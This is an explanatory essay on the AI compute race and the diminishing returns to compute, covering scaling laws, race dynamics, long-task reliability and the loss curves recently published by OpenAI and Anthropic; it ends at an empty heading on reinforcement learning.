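# The AI arms race and diminishing returns to compute: how far to push

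## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The compute race in artificial intelligence is the competition among a handful of companies, and increasingly between the United States and China, to acquire and use the most computing power. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. So far, more compute has fairly regularly produced better models, but each extra unit brings less improvement than the one before. Companies are still buying more. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put that year's expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion.

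Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology at the University of Edinburgh, asked in a 2026 episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down to Nearly the Speed of Light*: "How far do you go along a diminishing returns curve?" His first major project was on the guidance of nuclear missiles, and before turning to AI he spent years studying high-frequency trading, in which firms pay heavily to act a few billionths of a second sooner than their rivals. He told the hosts that his work on AI was in its "very early days", so he has no findings to report yet, and his remarks about motives are informed guesses.

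### From two chips to Manhattan

MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, an essay for the London Review of Books, traces the demand for compute to a lesson that AI researchers learned late. For decades, neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers called parameters, were often less effective than conventional methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, concluded that the trouble had been "mainly a question of scale". The proof came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won an annual image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, using two Nvidia graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom.

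For a couple of years after that, a typical research project still used no more than about eight chips. Then technology companies took over from university laboratories, and the compute behind leading models began to grow four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, compute grows 16-fold in two years and 64-fold in three. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg posted a picture of Hyperion, the data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a view of Manhattan. The outline covered most of the island's width and ran from downtown to past Central Park.

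The growth has not slowed since. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The largest data centre it lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI expects the Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

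MacKenzie was struck by the word "log" in a 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He meant this as encouragement, since it implies that spending more money will keep producing better models. But a logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input is multiplied by the same factor, so going from one unit of resources to ten would add only as much intelligence as going from ten to a hundred.

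MacKenzie suggests two motives for pushing on despite diminishing returns. One is the widespread sense that AI is a "winner takes all" business, where the company with the best model, even by a small margin, earns out of proportion to its lead and may gain a near-monopoly. The other is the hope that small improvements will at some point lead to a qualitative change, either to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches capable people at every sort of mental work, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. On the podcast he wondered whether that hope rests on "quasi-magical beliefs".

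He also has doubts about the curve itself. Sutskever has argued that human-written training text is running out because "we have but one internet". Machine-generated text may not replace it. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on Maltese, told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese online is poor machine translation, and that a developer who uses all of it gets a worse model than one who selects carefully. Much of the burden of the race also falls on people outside the industry. One gas-fired plant under construction in Pennsylvania, meant largely for data centres, will generate slightly more electricity than all of Scotland needs at its winter peak. MacKenzie mostly has this outside burden in mind when he writes, in the London Review of Books, of a "reckless race along the diminishing-returns curve".

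### What a unit of compute buys

Developers spend compute at several stages of a model's life, and get something different for it at each.

Pretraining comes first. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, which predicts each next piece from what came before, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make correct predictions more likely. The average error of those predictions is called the loss, and lower is better. The compute required grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest training run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for Elon Musk's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and skill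 with language, which the developer pays for once and every later user draws on.

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software strengthens whatever produced the high scores. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the developer can repeat this process an enormous number of times without human graders.

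Inference compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it. Unlike pretraining compute, it is needed again for every question. The amount per question used to be small, but reasoning models use more because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and longer chains often give better answers.

A developer can to some extent trade training compute for inference compute, which is used to run the model, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to a more pessimistic analysis, concedes that if a model can already manage a task with enough effort, letting it run longer often seems more efficient than training it further. But reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of extra running time. Both approaches have logarithmic returns. Forethought's *The Scaling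 Paradox* points to OpenAI's own charts for o1, its first reasoning model, where accuracy on competition mathematics rises by about the same amount each time training or inference compute is multiplied by a given factor.

The same chips can do all of these jobs. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules its training around the hours of peak customer use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a new data centre may be meant to train a better model or to serve paying customers, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside.

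### Total and marginal returns

Suppose that a model's score on some test rises by ten points whenever its developer multiplies spending on compute by ten. (The figures are invented.)

| Total spending | Score | Extra spending for this step | Points per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50 | | |
| $10 million | 60 | $9 million | 1.1 |
| $100 million | 70 | $90 million | 0.11 |
| $1 billion | 80 | $900 million | 0.011 |

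The total return is the score, which keeps rising. The marginal return is the gain from the next unit of spending, and it falls to a tenth of its former value at each step. People who disagree about whether AI progress is slowing are sometimes just comparing the total return with the marginal return. A developer that multiplied its compute by five every year would gain about seven points a year on this curve, and its progress would look steady to anyone who did not see its spending. Better chips offset some of the expense, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training still rises 3.5-fold a year.

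Whether a low marginal return is a reason to stop depends on what the extra points are worth. If ten more points bring in $200 million of sales, the developer should buy the steps that cost $9 million and $90 million but not the one that costs $900 million. Now suppose a rival already scores 80 and customers mostly choose whichever model scores higher. The last step then protects the developer's whole business instead of adding $200 million of sales, and it may well be worth the price. This is MacKenzie's first motive. To see the second, suppose there is no rival, but the developer believes there is a one-in-ten chance that a score of 80 brings a system worth $20 billion. That chance is worth $2 billion on average, more than twice the $900 million the step costs.

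The two motives would respond to different remedies. Removing the rivals, or binding them all to the same limit, would eliminate the first motive, but the second would drive even a monopolist. MacKenzie does not consider a more ordinary explanation. Returns in money need not diminish along with returns in test scores, so the last ten points might sell for more than $900 million even with no rival and no prospect of a miracle.

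The evidence for the first motive, rivalry, includes statements by the leaders of two AI labs. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors stopped as well, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make and conveniently put the blame on others, but they are also what one would expect to hear if rivalry were a major motive.

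The hope that more compute will bring a sudden jump in ability has less support. Abilities do sometimes appear abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly, and researchers disagree about how unpredictable these "emergent capabilities" are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance leapt once people prompted models to work step by step. But that leap came from a change of method, so it does little to support the idea that the next tenfold increase in compute will produce one by itself.

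### Three kinds of race

How far rivals will go also depends on what sort of race they are in, and the word covers at least three situations.

In a race with a finish line, the first to cross takes the prize and the others have little reason to continue, as when two laboratories seek the same patent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses "race" in this strict sense. Countries compete over the size of their economies, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of output settles the competition. The only finish line the paper identifies in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first AGI would confer one, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. However, believing that such a finish line exists may be enough to make countries race.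 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. When the expected prize is that large, arriving first matters far more than the marginal return on a unit of compute.

A contest over rank has no end. Each company's earnings this year depend on its position relative to the others, and next year they all have to spend again. If everyone doubles their spending, the ranking can stay the same while everyone ends up poorer. MacKenzie's winner-takes-all market is a contest over rank with very unequal prizes, although the phrase may suggest a race with a finish line. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines the two kinds of contest. It first describes AI as a "winner-take-all" contest that rewards the first to reach key capabilities, then describes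 a situation in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and keep much the same relative positions. The second description fits a contest over rank, since no company has won anything.

In an arms race, each side decides how much to do by watching what the other does, as high-frequency traders do when a competitor gets a faster connection. The hosts of Odd Lots, not MacKenzie himself, extended the comparison to AI, where they said "you can't fall behind" even as the economics get worse. This fear of loss can keep a company spending long after it has given up hope of a monopoly.

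One situation can be a race in more than one of these senses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people into a game that had a finish line and also let them respond to each other. An unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward and moved the player forward faster, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The paper reports that falling behind pushed people towards unsafe moves. A laboratory game with small stakes cannot show how a company's board would behave, but it suggests that the trailing side may be more likely to act unsafely.

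Firms can also react to each other by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms push a technology forward, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Once that risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, then when one stops, the other does too. If they find out slowly enough, one possible equilibrium is that both race until the disaster happens, even though both would have preferred to stop together.

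## How the gain from each extra unit of compute shrinks

Researchers have measured the returns to compute most carefully for pretraining, because there they can track a single number, the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, averaged over a large sample of text. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute.

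### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the best use of a budget

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors did not limit it. Each tenfold increase in compute, for example, therefore cut loss by the same percentage. The shape of the model, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect.

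Kaplan and colleagues found that when they used compute as efficiently as possible, loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. They saw no sign of the trend bending, though they noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds similar exponents, around 0.05.

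"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of the money. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size to find which size gave the lowest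 loss for each budget. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. Each method implied that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion.

To check, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Some of the compute that had seemed necessary for progress was therefore needed only because it had been split badly between model size and data.

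Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, so its short runs performed worse than they could have. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that also attributes the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their small models.

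### What ten times the compute buys

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers call L − E the reducible loss because better training can remove it.

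Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less text. The larger model cuts the first penalty by about α% of its value, and the lost text raises the second by about β% of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio at every budget and shrink together. For that to happen, N must grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting the growth of N into A/N^α gives

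L − E = K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is another constant. In the original fit α was about 0.339 and β about 0.285, so γ is about 0.155. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, which removes about 30% of it. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 looks much worse only because it applies to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove.

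In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the original fit was wrong. They did not have the underlying data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, gave about 20. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding in the published figures also made the fit worse.

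The refit gives α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which raises γ to about 0.178. It also brings the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute | Reducible loss left, original fit | Reducible loss left, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 70% | 66% |
| 100× | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000× | 34% | 29% |

Under the refit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90, but the floor E rises from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less loss to remove. At Chinchilla's budget, the next tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 0.07 under the original fit and about 0.05 under the refit. A drop of 0.05 would raise the probability that the model typically gives the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. In both fits, the gain from one more unit of compute falls to about a fourteenth or fifteenth of its former value each time total compute grows tenfold.

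These figures assume that a developer splits the budget perfectly and cares only about loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run. They accept a higher loss than they could have achieved with the same training budget.

Extrapolation adds more uncertainty, because a small error in an exponent causes a larger error in the prediction the further it is extrapolated, and the largest known training run has used more than 800 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Still, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Accurate scaling laws also depend on careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of training settings for each small model, they could see no scaling law, and they needed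 256 to get an accurate one.

### Altman's logarithm

Under a power law with a floor, each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before: 30% of the original reducible loss, then 21%, then 15%. Sam Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources differs from these laws because it implies that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, with no ceiling.

The two are consistent if intelligence is measured by the number of times a developer has halved the reducible loss. It then grows with the logarithm of compute, by one unit for every 49-fold or 90-fold increase. But the loss data give no reason to prefer this measure to others, and Altman (2025) does not define intelligence in the blog post *Three Observations*. He also counts data and inference compute among the resources, whereas Kaplan and Hoffmann dealt only with pretraining.

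Besides the logarithm, he observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". From this last point he concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

The whole case for spending depends on this third claim. Suppose intelligence rises by one point for each tenfold increase in compute. If each point doubles the model's value, value grows far more slowly than compute, and the financial returns on investment diminish too. If each point multiplies value by ten, value grows in proportion to compute. If the multiplier keeps growing, as "super-exponential" implies, every additional dollar eventually earns more than the last. Altman supports his second observation with price figures but offers no measurements for the third,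 and he runs a company that depends on investors believing it.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Customers pay for completed work, and loss is only a rough guide to how well a model does it. Loss predicts average scores across many tests fairly well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes that had stretched a limited supply of text in different ways, and their average benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. Lourie and colleagues cite a similar result, that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data.

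Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss fell. Changing the text they used to measure loss could reverse the ranking of two training datasets.

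Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain part of this for multiple-choice tests. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but the model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. A model might give the correct answer 30% and the most likely wrong answer 20%, then 35% and 40% after more training. Its loss has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. On a test of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer rose closely in step with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%, and marking answers simply right or wrong reduced it further.

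It may be better to predict accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using 130 experiments at Apple. On twelve benchmarks, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell roughly as a power of compute. A formula fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute to within about two percentage points on average. That range is small compared with the thousandfold increases at issue in the race, but the result suggests that task performance is more predictable than Lourie, Hu and Cho's count implies.

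The Apple formula produces an S-shaped curve. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute grows until accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses, reaches about 37%, and then shrinks. The same increase in compute may therefore bring rising returns on a hard test and falling returns on an easy one. A score may flatten near the top only because the test has no difficult questions left.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reliably predict later performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently on reasoning tasks after further training, and that the model with the lower loss sometimes did worse.

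Few researchers have tested usefulness directly. In a Yale experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either with help from one of 13 models or without a model. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. At that rate, a thousand times the compute would raise earnings per minute by about 56%. The return diminishes steeply for a single translator, but one training run serves every user. The models are now old and already translated well, so the figures may not carry over to other kinds of work.

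### Why small gains can matter on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide most of the benefit of better models. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of getting through n steps is p^n. The number of steps H that the model can complete with probability s is then

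H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. H is then 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps, at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and would hardly show up on a benchmark, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. Once accuracy is high, the gain in task length depends on the share of remaining errors removed rather than on the number of percentage points gained.

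None of this shows how much compute it takes to remove errors. Suppose, for illustration, that errors per step fell in the same proportion as reducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit. Ten times the compute would cut an error rate of 1% to 0.7% and lengthen the feasible task from 69 steps to 99. Another tenfold increase would lengthen it to 141. The second increase would add 42 steps where the first added 30, even though it brings a smaller improvement in loss. But it would require ten times as much compute, so the number of steps gained per unit of compute would fall to about a seventh.

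Sinha and colleagues are right that improvements in loss understate improvements in task length, but this doesn't show that more compute is worth the price. With these exponents, total value keeps pace with compute only if the value of a task grows faster than the sixth power of its length. That seems implausible in general, though it could hold around a threshold, such as the point where a model becomes reliable enough to do a job without a person checking every step. Errors per step may also fall much faster with compute than these exponents imply. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes of model from any one family.

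### When errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one error does not affect the chance of another, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions for illustration only, and their own experiments contradict them. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best model in this experiment got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15.

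To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the model made, and making the model larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. When the first error makes later ones more likely, a model tends to get further off course, even if it could in principle recover.

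Dependence between errors can also help. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs will be free of them. In the extreme case, a model with 99% accuracy per step whose errors all fell in the same 1% of runs would finish a task of any length 99% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than independent errors would imply and attributed this to positive correlation between errors. A better explanation is an error rate that rises as the task goes on, because correlation alone, with the average error rate unchanged, would usually make reliability fall more slowly.

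*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks that required sending requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a malformed request. The models completed the 20-part chains 33 percentage points more often than one would expect from multiplying their success rates on the separate parts. Some of that gap may come from the test's design, since few subtasks depended on one another and an efficient model could finish a chain without doing every subtask.

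A model can complete longer tasks if it repairs its own errors. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the length of task it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors. A developer might therefore gain more from a good checking procedure than from a larger pretraining run.

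Evidence from realistic work also does not fit the simple model. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, as in the table. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

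Ord has since concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish whether this is true. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the agent fails the hard ones early, and the failure rate on the remaining tasks falls even if the risk within each task never changes. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps, and accuracy fell even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. So the length of a task may itself make each step harder.

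The constant-error formula is therefore a useful baseline, but it doesn't forecast reliably. Falling pretraining loss alone doesn't seem to explain how quickly models have become able to complete longer tasks. METR found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 207 days. Training compute grows only about 2.5-fold in that time at the fivefold yearly rate Epoch AI reports. If errors per step had fallen only in proportion to reducible loss, each doubling would have required 49 to 90 times as much compute.

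## How new methods change the returns

The curves described so far show how loss falls as compute grows when the training method stays the same. Developers also keep finding better methods, each of which shifts the whole curve so that the same compute gives a lower loss. Researchers express these gains as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency triples, reaching the same performance takes a third of the compute.

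In the formula for reducible loss, efficiency (written F here) simply multiplies compute:

L − E = K/(F × C)^γ

The product F × C is called effective compute. With the exponent of 0.178 from Epoch AI's refit, tripling F cuts the reducible loss by about 18% with no extra compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any level of performance, but returns to further compute still diminish. The effect on the marginal return depends on how the developer uses the gain. If it aims for the same loss as before, it needs only a third of the compute, and the next unit of compute then reduces loss three times as much as it used to. If it uses as much compute as before, it reaches a lower loss, and the next unit reduces loss by about 18% less than it used to.

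### How quickly methods improve

Most estimates find that better methods make training compute around three times as efficient each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of threefold a year for pretraining and 3.5-fold for the whole training process, along with a much higher recent estimate of tenfold. It also reports that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources and finds that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If methods improve threefold a year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 15-fold a year.

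Analysts estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They take the improvement in models, subtract what a scaling law attributes to extra compute, and credit the rest to new methods. This works only if a new method helps small runs as much as large ones. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In the most extreme version of this pattern, a developer that stopped adding compute would soon gain nothing from new discoveries, because each one would need a larger run to be useful. A less worrying possible explanation for the pattern is that researchers who expect ever larger runs have little reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

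### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

AI companies usually keep their pretraining losses secret. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own repository. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call this code "a very good held out" test because they know it isn't public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it.

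The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists many of the figures. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in November 2026, reached 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw guesses from the chart's labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model built on the same pretraining, produced one of OpenAI's major mathematical results that year.

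Most of the improvement in loss is recent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Swedish site Techkoll gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

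Part of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer and so harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress and made the early years look too flat. The tokenizer change alone would not produce a steep fall in 2026.

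A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to gw, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

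A rough calculation supports gw. If the refit exponent also holds for OpenAI's code and the lowest possible loss on it is 0.5, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 12 times the effective compute, or about 36 times if the lowest possible loss is 0.6. Two years of normal progress, at 15-fold a year, would multiply effective compute by 225, so a delayed but otherwise ordinary improvement could account for the whole drop. However, the true exponent and lowest possible loss are unknown, and the calculation does not rule out a third explanation, that AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself.

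More data could separate these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. The 2026 models would fall further right on the old curve if OpenAI mainly used larger runs, and below it if its methods improved. Measuring every model on a larger body of text, with a correction for the tokenizer, would test for a measurement artefact. To learn whether AI sped up the research, one would also need to know how much human effort and experimental compute went into each improvement.

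Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's curve. Anthropic used different test data, so its loss levels are not comparable with OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.018 a year, then 0.025, then 0.043. The last rate is probably too high because it compares a released model with an unreleased one, and developers have a model for some time before they release it. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's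 loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, in which OpenAI had a backlog to clear, though both companies may have sped up somewhat.

### What loss leaves out

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot register what RL adds. To track the finished model they need a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version. 机器之心 gives these scores on Anthropic's version, next to OpenAI's own loss figures:

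| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have about the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

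Cunningham and colleagues report that, across the models in Epoch AI's data, each tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points. If Anthropic's scale is similar, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to increasing training compute about 11 times, and the step to o3 about 30 times. By contrast, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and it scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o.

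Loss can also fall faster without a matching acceleration in capability. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss, as happened with o1. The index could therefore have risen steadily if OpenAI gained more from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, but it suggests that a sevenfold acceleration in loss is a poor guide to how much faster the finished models are improving.

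### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

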